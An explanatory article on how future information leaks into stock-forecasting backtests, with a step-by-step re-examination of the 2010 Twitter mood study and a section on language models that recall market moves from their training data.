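Gençay's test showed that corrections for the number of trials can't detect that a backtest uses future data. To keep such data out, the builder has to ensure that a forecast made at time $t$ uses only information available at time $t$.

Each number in a dataset has a date it describes and a date it first became available. For example, the US government publishes October's inflation rate around the middle of November. Guan and Chen (2026) argue in *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* that forecasting benchmarks for language models routinely include figures that are stamped with the date being forecast but were not available when the forecast was due.

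Splitting the data by date controls which rows the model trains on, but a row can still contain future information. If the test row for 3 March includes an average of prices up to 6 March, the model's input contains information about the prices it is meant to predict, even though the split is correct.

### Shuffled days with overlapping outcomes

Suppose a model forecasts every day whether a price will be higher in five trading days, and the builder puts a random 80 per cent of the days into the training set. The five-day price changes that start on Monday and Tuesday share four of their five daily moves, so their correlation is 0.8. A test day has at least one neighbouring day in the training set 96 per cent of the time. That neighbour's price history is almost identical to the test day's, so the model can find it and copy its outcome.

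If two normally distributed quantities have an average of zero and a correlation of $\rho$, their signs agree with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

For $\rho = 0.8$, the copying model would be right about 79.5 per cent of the time on a pure random walk, where no real skill is possible.

Splitting the data by date still leaks a little future information into training, because the outcomes of the last few training days extend into the test period. A purged split prevents this by dropping those days.

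### Averages that reach forward

Model builders often subtract a moving average from a mood score, so that the score measures how unusual the day was. A centred average covers the $k$ days before and the $k$ days after that day, so it includes future information. Lachanski and Pav (2017), in *Shy of the Character Limit*, a critique of the Twitter mood study, show that subtracting a centred average can make a score with no predictive power look predictive.

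Let $d_t$ be the market's move on day $t$, independent from day to day and scaled to have a variance of 1. Suppose that mood merely follows the market:

$$X_t = b\,d_t + e_t$$

where $e_t$ is noise with variance $s^2$. Mood then has no relation to later moves. The builder subtracts the centred average:

$$C_t = X_t - \frac{1}{2k+1}\sum_{j=-k}^{k} X_{t+j}$$

Take a later day $u$, at most $k$ days ahead. Its mood $X_u$ is one of the $2k+1$ terms in the average, and it contains $b\,d_u$. So $C_t$ contains $-b\,d_u/(2k+1)$, and nothing else in $C_t$ is related to $d_u$. The covariance of the two is therefore $-b/(2k+1)$. The variance of $C_t$ is $(b^2+s^2)\frac{2k}{2k+1}$, which is close to $b^2+s^2$. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives

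$$\text{corr}(C_t, d_u) \approx -\frac{b}{\sqrt{b^2+s^2}}\cdot\frac{1}{2k+1}$$

For $k = 4$ and $b = s$, the correlation is about −0.08. It is negative because a rise on Thursday lifts Thursday's mood, which raises the average around Monday and makes Monday's mood look low by comparison. Lachanski and Pav checked the formula in simulations of a million days each. It remained a good approximation when they also divided the score by the window's standard deviation, and when they used fat-tailed noise.

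A correlation of 0.08 gives a hit rate of only about 52.7 per cent, but a model with several days of scores can do much better. If it has both the raw and the centred scores, it also has the averages, $M_t = X_t - C_t$. For $k = 4$, the average $M_{t-3}$ covers days $t-7$ to $t+1$, and $M_{t-4}$ covers days $t-8$ to $t$. Therefore

$$X_{t+1} = X_{t-8} + 9\,(M_{t-3} - M_{t-4})$$

A linear model with enough past scores can therefore calculate tomorrow's mood exactly. When $b = s$, tomorrow's mood has a correlation of 0.71 with tomorrow's move, and the model gets the direction right 75 per cent of the time.

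### Smoothing and scaling

Some model builders smooth the whole price history, or separate it into a slow trend and faster fluctuations, before they split it into training and test data. Many of these methods calculate each day's value from prices before and after that day. A simple smoother replaces each price with the average of itself and its two neighbours. If the prices on three days are 100, 101 and 104, the middle day's smoothed value is 101.67. A model given this value and the first two prices can calculate the third, because three times 101.67 minus 201 is about 104.

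Smoothing also raises measured accuracy when the builder scores the model against the smoothed price. The next change in a five-day trailing average depends on five daily moves, four of which have already happened. On a random walk, a forecaster who predicts the average's direction from the sum of those four moves is right 85 per cent of the time. This uses no future information, but nobody can trade at the average, and the same forecaster is right about the actual price only 50 per cent of the time.

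Neural networks train better when their inputs have similar sizes, so model builders scale each input, either by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation or by mapping its lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1. Calculating these statistics from the full history leaks information from the test period into training, but it usually changes the score very little.

Scaling each short window by its own lowest and highest price is a far more serious leak if the window includes the day to be forecast. Suppose a window holds 20 known prices and the target. If none of the known prices has been scaled to 1, the target must be the highest, so the price will rise. If today's price has been scaled to 1, the price will fall. Likewise, the price will fall if none of the known prices has been scaled to 0, and rise if today's price has. On a random walk, this reveals the direction on about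 38 per cent of days, so a model that guesses on the rest will be right about 69 per cent of the time.

### Trades at prices from before the signal

A daily price record usually contains the open, high, low, close and trading volume in one row. A rule that buys at the open whenever the share closes above its open makes money on every trade, but nobody could follow it because the close isn't known at the open. Code can easily make the same mistake by calculating a signal from the complete row for 3 March and then booking the trade at the opening price in that row.

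### Revised figures and missing companies

Suppose a statistics agency reports in April that employers added 150,000 jobs in March, then revises the figure to 90,000 in June. Many databases keep only the latest number. A backtest of April trades that uses such a database would include the 90,000 figure, a sign of weak hiring that investors did not have at the time.

Prices adjusted for share splits can also contain future information. If a company has since split its shares 4-for-1 and 10-for-1, a 2016 price of $40 appears in the database as $1. Companies usually split their shares after a long rise, so a very low old price is a hint that the share did well later.

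Using today's list of companies also brings future information into a backtest. Someone who tests a strategy from 2016 on today's index members leaves out companies that collapsed and includes some that joined the index later because they had grown. Suppose a rule buys equal amounts of 100 shares that have each fallen by half, and 40 then double while 60 become worthless. Buying all 100 loses 20 per cent, but a list of today's companies contains only the 40, so the rule appears to double the money.

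### Text with the wrong time or the answer in it

If a US company reports its results at 16:05 New York time, five minutes after the market closes, a database that uses California time records the time as 13:05. If the model's builder mistakes this for New York time, the report appears to come out almost three hours before the close, and the backtest can buy at the close and earn the overnight jump that the report caused. A backtest also uses future information if it averages all of a day's posts up to midnight and trades at that day's close.

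Some posts state the price move directly, such as "TSLA tumbled after the announcement", an example from Zhang and Zhang. This is harmless if the model forecasts the next day's move, but if the post is among the inputs for the move it describes, the model can take the direction from the text instead of forecasting it.

They also warn about events that people discuss for several days. Posts from two days after an earnings report often mention how the share reacted. A random split can put those posts in the training data and the day of the report in the test data. A third warning, about news that spreads from one company to its rivals, seems too broad. Posts about Intel's results that appear before a forecast for its competitor AMD are legitimate information, and they leak only if the split ignores time.

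### One fault at a time

*When Alpha Disappears* (2026) provides the clearest measurements of these faults. The researchers built a correct backtest, then broke one rule at a time and kept everything else the same. They used daily prices and volumes for 439 S&P 500 companies and 186 companies from the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. For each year from 2016 to 2024, they trained on earlier data and tested on that year.

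The six forecasters were a fixed momentum rule that ranks shares by their past 20-day return, ridge regression, a decision-tree model called LightGBM, a network that also uses data on related companies, an LSTM and a transformer. Each day, each forecaster ranked the shares by expected return over the next 5 or 20 days. The simulated portfolio held the top tenth and paid 0.05 per cent of the value it traded. In the correct version, the forecast used data up to the close and the portfolio traded at the next morning's open.

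For ridge regression on US shares at the five-day horizon, the correct backtest had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.68. Adding features whose averaging windows ended three days after the forecast date raised it by 19.43. Trading at the same day's open raised it by 21.65, and scaling with full-sample statistics by 0.00. The averages for the four more complex models, over both horizons, follow the same pattern:

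| Fault | Added Sharpe ratio, US | Added Sharpe ratio, China |
|---|---|---|
| Averages that reach three days ahead | 12.10 | 15.68 |
| Signal from the full day, trade at that day's open | 12.04 | 15.94 |
| Links between companies estimated partly from future returns | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Scaling with full-sample statistics | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Signal from the close, trade at the same close | 0.07 | 0.06 |

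The two large faults also raised the measures of forecasting skill, and for ridge regression they raised the Sharpe ratio in all nine years in both markets. The faults were not revealed by assuming higher trading costs. At a cost of 0.5 per cent, the Sharpe ratio of the correct ridge backtest on US shares fell to −2.43, while both faulty versions stayed above 14.

Nobody would believe a Sharpe ratio of 20, but a milder form of the same error could produce a believable 2. Trading at the same day's open raised even the momentum rule's Sharpe ratio by about 6.6, although the current day is only one of the 20 days in its signal.

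The LSTM and the transformer gained less from the leak than the tree model did, and the paper concludes that some kinds of model are more sensitive to leaks. Limited training could also explain the difference, because the two networks made a single pass over at most 12,000 examples and may have learned less in general.

The correct backtest probably also overstates the strategy's performance a little. The number of US companies in the data stays between 422 and 439 on every day from 2010 to 2024, which suggests that the list was drawn from companies that survived, and the paper acknowledges that it does not fully reconstruct the list for each date. Every version of the backtest uses the same companies, so this bias affects the 0.68 much more than the differences between versions.

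### Why some leaks matter so much more

How much a feature reveals about tomorrow's move depends mostly on the weight it gives tomorrow's value. In a centred average with $k$ days on each side, that weight is $1/(2k+1)$, or one ninth for a nine-day window. In a full-sample mean over 3,000 days, it is only 1/3,000, and because the mean is the same on every date, it can't distinguish days that rise from days that fall. In contrast, a day's closing price, used at that day's open, contains the whole of the day's move.

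The links between companies represent which shares move together. These links change slowly, and knowing them a few months early gives little help in predicting whether the shares will rise or fall.

For models that use only prices, trading at the same close that produced the signal is a small fault because the signal contains nothing from after the trade. If a news model counted evening headlines as part of the day and traded at that day's close, the gain could be very large. Lopez-Lira and Tang's 93 per cent hit rate for overnight returns suggests this.

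In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) found similarly large differences outside finance. Roth ran correct and faulty versions of the same procedure on 2,047 datasets, most without a time order, and compared their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Fitting a scaler on the full dataset made no measurable difference. Picking the best of ten model configurations by their test scores raised the AUC by 0.040 on average. Copying test rows into the training data also raised it, and more so for flexible models that can memorise single rows. The same leak can occur in news data when several outlets reprint a story and copies end up in both the training and test sets.

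Textbooks tend to warn most prominently about scaling, and Roth argues that this emphasis is backwards. Roth also says that every leak must be prevented, because a dataset's size and shape don't reliably predict how much damage a leak will do. Both positions make sense. Builders can fix the scaling with a line of code, so they have no reason to leave it wrong. A reader deciding whether to believe a score of 65 per cent should first check trade timing, forward-looking averages and shuffled data, and shouldn't dismiss a study only because its data was scaled on the full sample.

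How much shuffling inflates a test score depends on the data. In 14 of Roth's datasets with genuine timestamps, a random split raised the AUC by 0.023 on average compared with a test in time order. In 92 currency datasets it made almost no difference (−0.006). A random split raises the score only if neighbouring rows share outcomes or patterns that the model can learn from the training rows and use on the test rows.

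### An audit of financial-news models

News data contain many such patterns. In *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026), Xue, Guesmi and colleagues tested 16 combinations of text features and models on 49,799 articles covering 64 stock exchanges. The models predicted whether a share would rise or fall over one trading day. The researchers trained them on articles from before April 2025, chose settings using articles from April and May, and tested on 17,279 articles from June to August. They then repeated the exercise, splitting the articles at random instead of by date.

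They scored the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between forecast and actual directions. It is zero for a model that always predicts a rise and 1 for a perfect model. If rises and falls are equally common in both the forecasts and the outcomes, an MCC of $m$ corresponds to an accuracy of $(1+m)/2$. The approximate accuracies in the last column come from this formula.

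| Features and model | MCC, random split | MCC, split by date | Approximate accuracy, random and by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights from titles, logistic regression | 0.022 | 0.013 | 51.1%, 50.7% |
| Word weights plus numerical data, random forest | 0.157 | 0.032 | 57.9%, 51.6% |
| MiniLM (a small language model) on titles, random forest | 0.178 | 0.033 | 58.9%, 51.7% |
| FinBERT (a version of BERT for financial text) on titles, logistic regression | 0.068 | 0.060 | 53.4%, 53.0% |
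| FinBERT, trained further on these titles | 0.112 | 0.064 | 55.6%, 53.2% |

Shuffling made a model that was barely better than a coin toss look close to 59 per cent accurate. The gap was widest for flexible models with many inputs, which can memorise how a company or topic performed in a particular month. Xue and colleagues also attribute the gap to near-duplicate articles and overlapping return periods.

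The random-split score was up to 6.5 times the date-split score, but this ratio is unstable when the date-split score is close to zero. On a second collection of 106,619 articles, a random forest scored 0.029 on the random split and 0.001 on the date split, a ratio of 28.9. The difference between the two scores, less than 0.03 here, is more informative. Some of this difference may come from real changes in the market, since the second collection spans the start of the Covid pandemic.

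Few of the general models exceeded about 53 per cent accuracy on the dated test. One larger network averaged a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.085, with a spread of 0.044 between training runs. A consensus of commercial language models reached 0.108, though their training data may have included information about the test months.

The one promising exception was news about mergers and acquisitions. A simple word-based model trained on these articles had an MCC of 0.138 (95 per cent interval 0.066 to 0.205) on 786 test articles, or roughly 57 per cent accuracy. Xue and colleagues chose this category after trying twelve, but the result remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for the twelve categories. It is still fragile, because retraining the model with the more recent validation articles included halved the MCC to 0.068, and a model of the same kind had no skill on US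 merger news from 2009 to 2020.

The paper describes the return for after-hours news as running from the close to the next open in one place and from open to open in another. The close-to-open return would include the untradable overnight jump.

### Keeping the future out

Point-in-time data record what was available on each date. To build them, researchers store each value's publication date and the period it describes, keep the original figure when an agency revises it, and use each date's actual list of companies, including those that later failed. Guan and Chen built a point-in-time test with forecasts at each month-end from April 2023 to March 2026. They delayed economic figures to match their release and used the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's archived daily estimates for the current month's unpublished inflation rate. Delaying a series does not undo later revisions, so researchers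 also need an archive of the figures as first published.

Averages and scales should come from trailing windows only. For the mood score, Lachanski and Pav replace the centred window with one that ends on the forecast date:

$$Z_t = \frac{X_t - \text{mean}(X_{t-k},\dots,X_t)}{\text{sd}(X_{t-k},\dots,X_t)}$$

Text data needs a cutoff time that is precise to the minute. Xue and colleagues converted every timestamp to the exchange's local time and moved articles from the last 30 minutes of trading to the next session. Zhang and Zhang recommend keeping all posts about the same event on one side of the split.

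A builder can also test the finished pipeline for leaks by altering the future:

1. Pick a date, run the whole pipeline and save the forecast for that date.
2. Change all the data after that date, for example by replacing the prices with random ones.
3. Run everything again with the same random seed, including the cleaning, smoothing and scaling.
4. Compare the two forecasts. If they differ, future data reached the first one.

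*When Alpha Disappears* reports a version of this test on 2024 data. Changing the future data left the correct pipeline's scores unchanged but moved those of a pipeline whose averages included later days. A second test, for trades at the same day's open, replaced that day's high, low, close and volume with values available at the open. The correct pipeline's results changed only slightly, while the faulty one's Sharpe ratio fell by 35 on US shares and by 20 on Chinese shares.

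Altering future data can't reveal errors that were already in the downloaded data. If an agency revised a March figure in June, the revised figure still has a March date, so it stays the same when the tester scrambles everything after March. The test also misses a list that includes only surviving companies, a post with the wrong timestamp, and a language model that read about the test period during training. For the revised figure, the company list and the post, the tester has to find out where each value came from and when it first became available.

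## The Twitter mood study, checked step by step

The 87.6 per cent figure for the Dow Jones Industrial Average comes from *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, an October 2010 preprint by Bollen, Mao and Zeng. A revised version appeared in the *Journal of Computational Science* in 2011. The study tested whether the mood of ordinary Twitter users could improve forecasts of the Dow's daily closing value. It compared several models over a short test period and used a mood score built partly from later days, but it gave enough detail for readers to recalculate its main claims.

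### Seven mood series from 2008

The researchers collected 9,853,498 tweets that about 2.7 million people posted between 28 February and 19 December 2008. They used only tweets in which people described their own state, with phrases such as "I feel" or "makes me", and dropped any that contained a link. The tweets did not have to mention shares. The researchers thought a calm public might invest differently from an anxious one.

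The researchers used two tools to score the mood of each day's tweets. OpinionFinder, an existing program, supplied lists of 2,718 positive and 4,912 negative words, and the day's score was the ratio of positive to negative tweets. They built the second tool, GPOMS, to score six moods, which they called Calm, Alert, Sure, Vital, Kind and Happy. They expanded the 72 terms of a psychological questionnaire to 964 by searching a Google collection of web phrases for words that often occur alongside the originals.

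The scores did reflect public feeling. Calm dropped sharply the day before the November 2008 US presidential election, and Happy jumped on Thanksgiving.

### Forty-nine tests of mood against prices

Bollen and colleagues used a Granger causality test to find out whether any of the seven series predicted the Dow. The test compares two linear models of the daily change in the index, one using only the changes of the past few days and one that also uses the mood scores of those days. If the second model explains significantly more, mood is said to "Granger-cause" the index, which means only that mood helps predict it.

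They ran the test for each series with one to seven days of history, on data from 28 February to 3 November. Four of the 49 results passed at the 5 per cent level, where chance alone would produce two or three on average. All four were for Calm, with two to five days of history. The lowest p-value was 0.013, well above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.001 for 49 tests. They also reported a p-value of 0.009 for August to October alone, but choosing that period widens the search further.

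The tests in a column are not independent. The test with four days of history includes all the mood scores in the test with three, so one chance correlation can produce low p-values in several tests. A commenter under mathbabe's *Academic publishing versus retraction* (2015), a blog post critical of the study, defended the result by arguing that random noise would not put all the low p-values in one column, which would be a good argument if the tests were independent. Even if each mood counts as a single test, the threshold for seven tests is 0.007, and Calm does not meet it.

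The timing is also odd. Lachanski and Pav point out that in earlier research, news and mood affect prices almost at once, and the effects mostly fade within a day or two. Calm had no significant effect with one day of history (p = 0.272), but it did with two to five days.

### Fifteen days in December

The 87.6 per cent comes from a separate test with a neural network that adds its own neurons as it learns. Its inputs were the Dow's last three closing values and, in most versions, one or two mood series for the same three days. The researchers trained it on data up to 28 November and tested it on 1 to 19 December 2008, which has 15 trading days. They tried eight sets of inputs:

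| Inputs besides the Dow's last three closes | Days right out of 15 | Directional accuracy | Average error on the index value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 73.3% | 1.94% |
| OpinionFinder | 11 | 73.3% | 1.95% |
| Calm | 13 | 86.7% | 1.83% |
| Calm and Alert | 9 | 60.0% | 2.03% |
| Calm and Sure | 7 | 46.7% | 2.13% |
| Calm and Vital | 9 | 60.0% | 2.05% |
| Calm and Kind | 11 | 73.3% | 1.85% |
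| Calm and Happy | 12 | 80.0% | 1.79% |

The best version got two more days right than the network that used only prices. The seven versions with mood data averaged 68.6 per cent accuracy, below the 73.3 per cent for prices alone.

Two extra correct days are weak evidence. If the Calm network and the price network disagreed on only two days and the Calm network was right on both, a fair coin would do the same one time in four. If they disagreed on more days, the same two-day lead would be even weaker evidence. A model whose true accuracy was 73.3 per cent would get 13 or more days right about one time in five.

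The score for prices alone is surprisingly high. The Dow rose on seven of the 15 days and fell on eight, so someone who always predicted the same direction would have been right on at most eight days. But the index kept changing direction, and someone who always predicted the opposite of the previous day's move would have been right on 11 days, as many as the price network. A network trained on the erratic market of 2008 could have learned a rule that simple.

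An accuracy of 87.6 per cent is impossible over 15 days. Thirteen correct days make 86.7 per cent and 14 make 93.3, so somebody probably swapped two digits. Bollen and colleagues' 2011 abstract has 86.7, but their paragraph on chance still has 87.6. By then the press had spread the higher number.

### The chance calculation

Bollen and colleagues did ask whether luck could explain the score. A coin can produce exactly 13 correct days in 105 ways out of $2^{15}$, or 32,768, which is 0.32 per cent. They then allowed for the possibility that they had happened to choose a favourable period. They counted about 10.9 periods of the same length in their data and calculated the probability that at least one would give this result:

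$$1 - (1 - 0.0032)^{10.9} = 0.034$$

From this 3.4 per cent they concluded that neither chance nor a lucky choice of period was a likely explanation.

The calculation should use the probability of 13 *or more* correct days, which is 121/32,768, or 0.37 per cent. This raises the final figure to just under 4 per cent. The number of periods is also slightly wrong, because the researchers divided a count of weekdays by 20, although a period of 20 calendar days has only about 15 trading days. The data cover nearly 14 such periods, which raises the figure to 5 per cent.

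The third correction matters far more. The researchers tried eight versions of the network and calculated the odds for the best one as if it were the only one. Eight versions on 11 periods make 88 chances of a lucky result:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0037)^{88} \approx 0.28$$

With 14 periods the probability is about a third. These figures assume that the trials are independent, so they are too high to the extent that the eight versions resemble each other, which they must because they all use the same prices. The figures are also too high if the researchers fixed the test period before they saw any results, because then only the eight versions count and the probability is about 3 per cent. But GPOMS itself had gone through many versions, according to a 2011 presentation by Bollen and Mao that Lachanski and Pav cite, and each could have been another trial.

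Luck alone would therefore produce a score this good between one time in 30 and one time in three, depending on choices the reader can't see. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for 13 correct out of 15 is 62 to 96 per cent, before any allowance for picking the best version.

### The test period and the data left out

The researchers said they chose 1 to 19 December because the Dow had stabilised after months of volatility and because no unusual social or cultural events took place. Nobody could have known either of these things on 28 November. The Dow was also less stable than this suggests. It stayed between about 8,100 and 8,950 points, but fell by 680 points, or 7.7 per cent, on the first day of the test.

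According to Lachanski and Pav, the researchers had tweets from 2006 onwards but began their sample on 28 February 2008 without giving a reason. They ended the Granger tests on 3 November to exclude the public's reaction to the election and Thanksgiving, yet they trained the network on data that included both. The Granger tests used only 342,255 of the 9.85 million tweets, and the article doesn't explain how the researchers arrived at the smaller number. Lachanski and Pav found 787,715 tweets with significant mood content for the same period.

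### Did later days reach the model?

To put the mood series on a common scale, Bollen and colleagues compared each day's score with a window of days centred on it. Lachanski and Pav showed that this method can make a useless score look predictive. The 2011 article states, though the preprint does not, that the network used the raw values "to avoid so-called 'in-sample' bias". If so, the centred window did not inflate the 86.7 per cent accuracy.

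It may still have affected the Granger tests. The article doesn't make clear whether those tests used raw or adjusted scores, and it never gives the window's width, so nobody outside the team can calculate the size of the bias.

Volodymyr Kuleshov argued in a 2011 working paper, which Lachanski and Pav discuss, that the network had its own leak because the researchers had scaled its inputs to between 0 and 1 using the training and test data together. He is right in principle, but this did not change the scaled prices. The Dow's highest and lowest closes of the whole period, about 13,058 in May and 7,552 on 20 November, both came before the test, so the scale would have been the same without the test data. A mood series could have reached a new extreme in December, but that would have changed its scaled values only a little.

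The average errors are harder to explain. Repeating the previous day's close would have been off by about 2.5 per cent on average in those three weeks, and every version of the network did better, including the one that saw only prices. Cutting that error by almost a quarter with only three past closing values would be remarkable. The reversals in December may explain part of the improvement and an undetected fault the rest, but there is no way to tell without the network's daily forecasts.

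The study also claimed that mood affects prices in a non-linear way. Its evidence was that Happy added nothing to Calm in a linear test (p = 0.66) but lowered the network's average error from 1.83 to 1.79 per cent. Lachanski and Pav object that one would expect the same results if Happy were pure noise. Adding Happy also lowered the network's directional accuracy from 86.7 to 80 per cent.

### The replication

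A critic first raised the statistical problems in a letter to the journal. According to mathbabe's account, which gives only the critic's side, two outside reviewers saw merit in the letter, and one thought it showed that the performance claims were "severely exaggerated". One of the study's authors then signed a long, hostile review, and the editor rejected the letter.

Lachanski and Pav published the fullest check in 2017. They bought from Twitter all the surviving tweets that matched the study's mood phrases. Their final sample had 10.67 million tweets from July 2007 to December 2008, and they estimated that it included about 90 per cent of the original data. They could not use GPOMS, because its details are not public and the original team gave no meaningful reply to requests for help that began in 2012. Instead they built two calmness scores from lists of composed and anxious words.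 For their main tests they used the one that looked much like the published Calm series.

In the original period, this score gave Granger p-values of 0.029 to 0.084, close to the published result. When Lachanski and Pav added the earlier months, the p-values rose to between 0.126 and 0.294. A real effect should become clearer with more data, so they concluded that the start date had probably helped to produce the original finding. Their method favoured the original study, because they tried several ways of handling weekend tweets and reported the lowest p-value each time.

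They then trained a linear and a non-linear model on data up to 3 November 2008 and tested them on the next 40 trading days, which include the original 15. They did this with and without the mood score, and with both start dates:

| Model | Training data from | Accuracy without mood | Accuracy with mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | July 2007 | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| Non-linear | July 2007 | 67.5% | 57.5% |
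| Linear | February 2008 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Non-linear | February 2008 | 50.0% | 55.0% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the highest-scoring model used no Twitter data. Over the four pairs, the models without mood data made 95 correct forecasts out of 160, and the models with mood data made 94.

Forty days are too few to rule out a small effect, since the standard error is about 8 points, but they are enough to test the original claim of 86.7 per cent accuracy, at least for this mood score. The best model with mood got 62.5 per cent, and the upper limit of its 95 per cent interval is 76 per cent, well below that claim.

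The replication has two weaknesses. People had deleted some of the tweets by the time Lachanski and Pav bought them, though Lachanski and Pav think it very unlikely that the missing tweets affected the result. The more serious weakness is that the replication used a different mood algorithm. While GPOMS stays private, nobody can check whether it detects something that simpler word lists miss, as a defender of the study could argue. With 964 weighted terms, it could also easily fit chance patterns in one year of data.

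### The Twitter fund

Pav simulated a forecaster who is always 86.7 per cent accurate and got a yearly Sharpe ratio of more than 8. Lachanski's later estimate, which allowed for trading costs, was still above 5.

Derwent Capital Markets, a London firm run by Paul Hawtin, licensed the researchers' algorithm and launched a £25 million fund to trade on the finding, according to Finextra's *After closing Twitter-based fund, Derwent offers sentiment software to day traders*. In July 2011 the firm reported predicting the Dow's daily direction with 80 to 90 per cent accuracy in a six-month trial (Bischoff, 2011, *Derwent Capital's 'Twitter fund' sees negative sentiment and expects downturn*).

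The fund traded for one month, returned 1.86 per cent and closed, Hawtin later told the *Financial Times*. That return beat the market and the average hedge fund, according to The Next Web's *That Twitter-based hedge fund?* (2012). In an email quoted in Institutional Investor's *Derwent Capital Markets Closes Twitter Fund*, Hawtin blamed the closure on nervous investors after the market falls of August 2011. The firm turned its software into a platform for private traders and put the business up for auction in February 2013. Bidding closed at £120,000, against a guide price of almost £5 million, according to IR Impact's *DCM Capital auctions itself online* (2013).

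The closure does not prove that the method failed, though critics often cite it as proof. A fund can close for lack of investors however good its forecasts are, and one month of returns is very little evidence. The size of the return is better evidence. If the Dow moves 0.7 per cent on a typical day, a fund that staked all its money on the direction and was right 80 per cent of the time would gain about 9 per cent in a month. Derwent may have staked less or traded other things, but a firm with such forecasts would hardly have needed outside investors for long.

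### Later evidence on tweets

Lachanski and Pav read 3,000 of the tweets in their sample and found none relevant to the value of a share. Their result therefore counts against the idea that the general public's mood predicts a share index from day to day. It is much weaker evidence about models that read company news or investors' posts, such as the GPT-4 headline strategy of Lopez-Lira and Tang.

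Bollen had become cautious by 2012. He told a reporter that his system was not a prediction machine and that "We're still establishing that these effects actually exist", as quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Will Twitter Ever Be Able To Predict The Stock Market?*. Later, with Huina Mao and Scott Counts, he used a simpler measure, how bullish Twitter users were about the market. This helped explain daily index returns, but the effect reversed four days later, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Does Finance Twitter Predict Abnormal Stock Returns?*. A reversal suggests that enthusiasm pushes prices up for a few days without adding information about what the shares are worth.

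Tweets may be more useful around particular events. Azar and Lo (2016), in *The Wisdom of Twitter Crowds*, studied tweets about the Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings. Saft (2016), in *Low-hanging fruit from tweet sentiment investing plucked*, reported that traders could have profited from those tweets. He also described a newer study in which tweets still predicted market moves but less well than before, apparently because investors had begun to trade on them. The Federal Reserve normally holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so even a real edge would take many years to distinguish from luck.

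## Language models that have already read the test period

Scrambling the future data can't expose leakage from the text a language model was trained on. A language model learns by predicting the next word across a large collection of text. If that text runs up to 2024, it contains the news of 2020 and later reporting on how prices reacted. When a tester asks the model to forecast from a 2020 headline, the score reflects recall of what happened as well as forecasting skill.

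On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. Its shares tripled that day and rose about another 318 per cent the next. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, only the company's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the share had closed up or down. The model put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up". A backtest that gives this model the Kodak headline will record a correct forecast, but the model would have given the same answer without it.

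### Asking a model what it remembers

Gao and colleagues turned the Kodak question into a general measure. They ask whether a share rose or fell on a given date, and allow the answer "unknown". A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so they can read off the probability of each answer and add up the two that commit to a direction:

$$L = P_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}}$$

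A value near 1 means that the model claims to know the outcome, and a value near 0 means that it abstains.

They collected 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 and asked this question about the trading day after each one. The model abstained almost completely on 42 per cent of these days and gave an $L$ of at least 0.95 on 23 per cent. Its training text ends in December 2023, and in 7,806 questions about 2024, $L$ never reached 0.0001. This sudden drop is hard to explain unless the model's answers about earlier years came from its training text.

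A confident answer can still be wrong. Gao and colleagues found that shares returned about 0.26 per cent more the next day when the model leaned fully towards "up" than when it leaned neither way. The returns had a standard deviation of about 4.3 per cent, so the average move on these days was probably between 2 and 3 per cent. Trading on perfect recall would have earned that whole move. By the formula $(2p-1)m$, a gain of 0.26 per cent corresponds to a hit rate of roughly 55 per cent. The model's confident answers therefore seem to include a few remembered moves, like Kodak's, among many guesses.

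Newer models recall longer periods much better. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without supplying any data. The model got the direction right 75 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.55. For 2022, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a correlation of 0.52, and Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, only 0.06.

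Models also remember prices and the effects of events. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 on 2,000 questions about the period from January 2022 to June 2023. Average scores ranged from 85 per cent on questions about a share's price on a given date to 93 per cent on questions about how shares reacted to events. Price answers within 1 per cent received full marks.

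### Whether the memory reaches the forecast

A model can remember an outcome without using it. To test for use, Gao and colleagues compared the forecasts on days the model remembered with those on days it didn't. They asked Llama whether each headline was good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share, and fitted the regression

$$r = \varphi F + \eta L + \delta\,(F \times L) + \text{company and date effects} + \text{error}$$

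where $r$ is the next day's return and $F$ is the forecast. If the model only judges the headline, its forecast should be worth as much on days it doesn't remember as on days it does, and $\delta$ should be zero. The estimate was 0.162, with a t-statistic of 3.64. A one-step better forecast went with an extra return of 0.14 per cent when $L$ was 0 and 0.30 per cent when $L$ was 1. Without the memory terms, the figure was 0.21 per cent, so roughly a third of the forecast's apparent value in this sample came from remembered days.

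The regression may attribute to memorization an effect that has another cause. The model has memorized days with heavy press coverage, and shares move more on those days, so a correct reading of the headline earns more even without memorization. Gao and colleagues point out that the interaction is not significant in 2024, but $L$ was practically zero all year, so the 2024 data can't show whether the effect depends on $L$. The fall in $L$ to almost zero after the cutoff is better evidence than the lack of a significant interaction.

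The same test found a smaller effect when the model used company earnings calls to predict a firm's capital spending two quarters ahead. The model's output rarely included a claim to remember the answer, and a one-standard-deviation increase in $L$ raised the value of the forecast by about 12 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for share prices.

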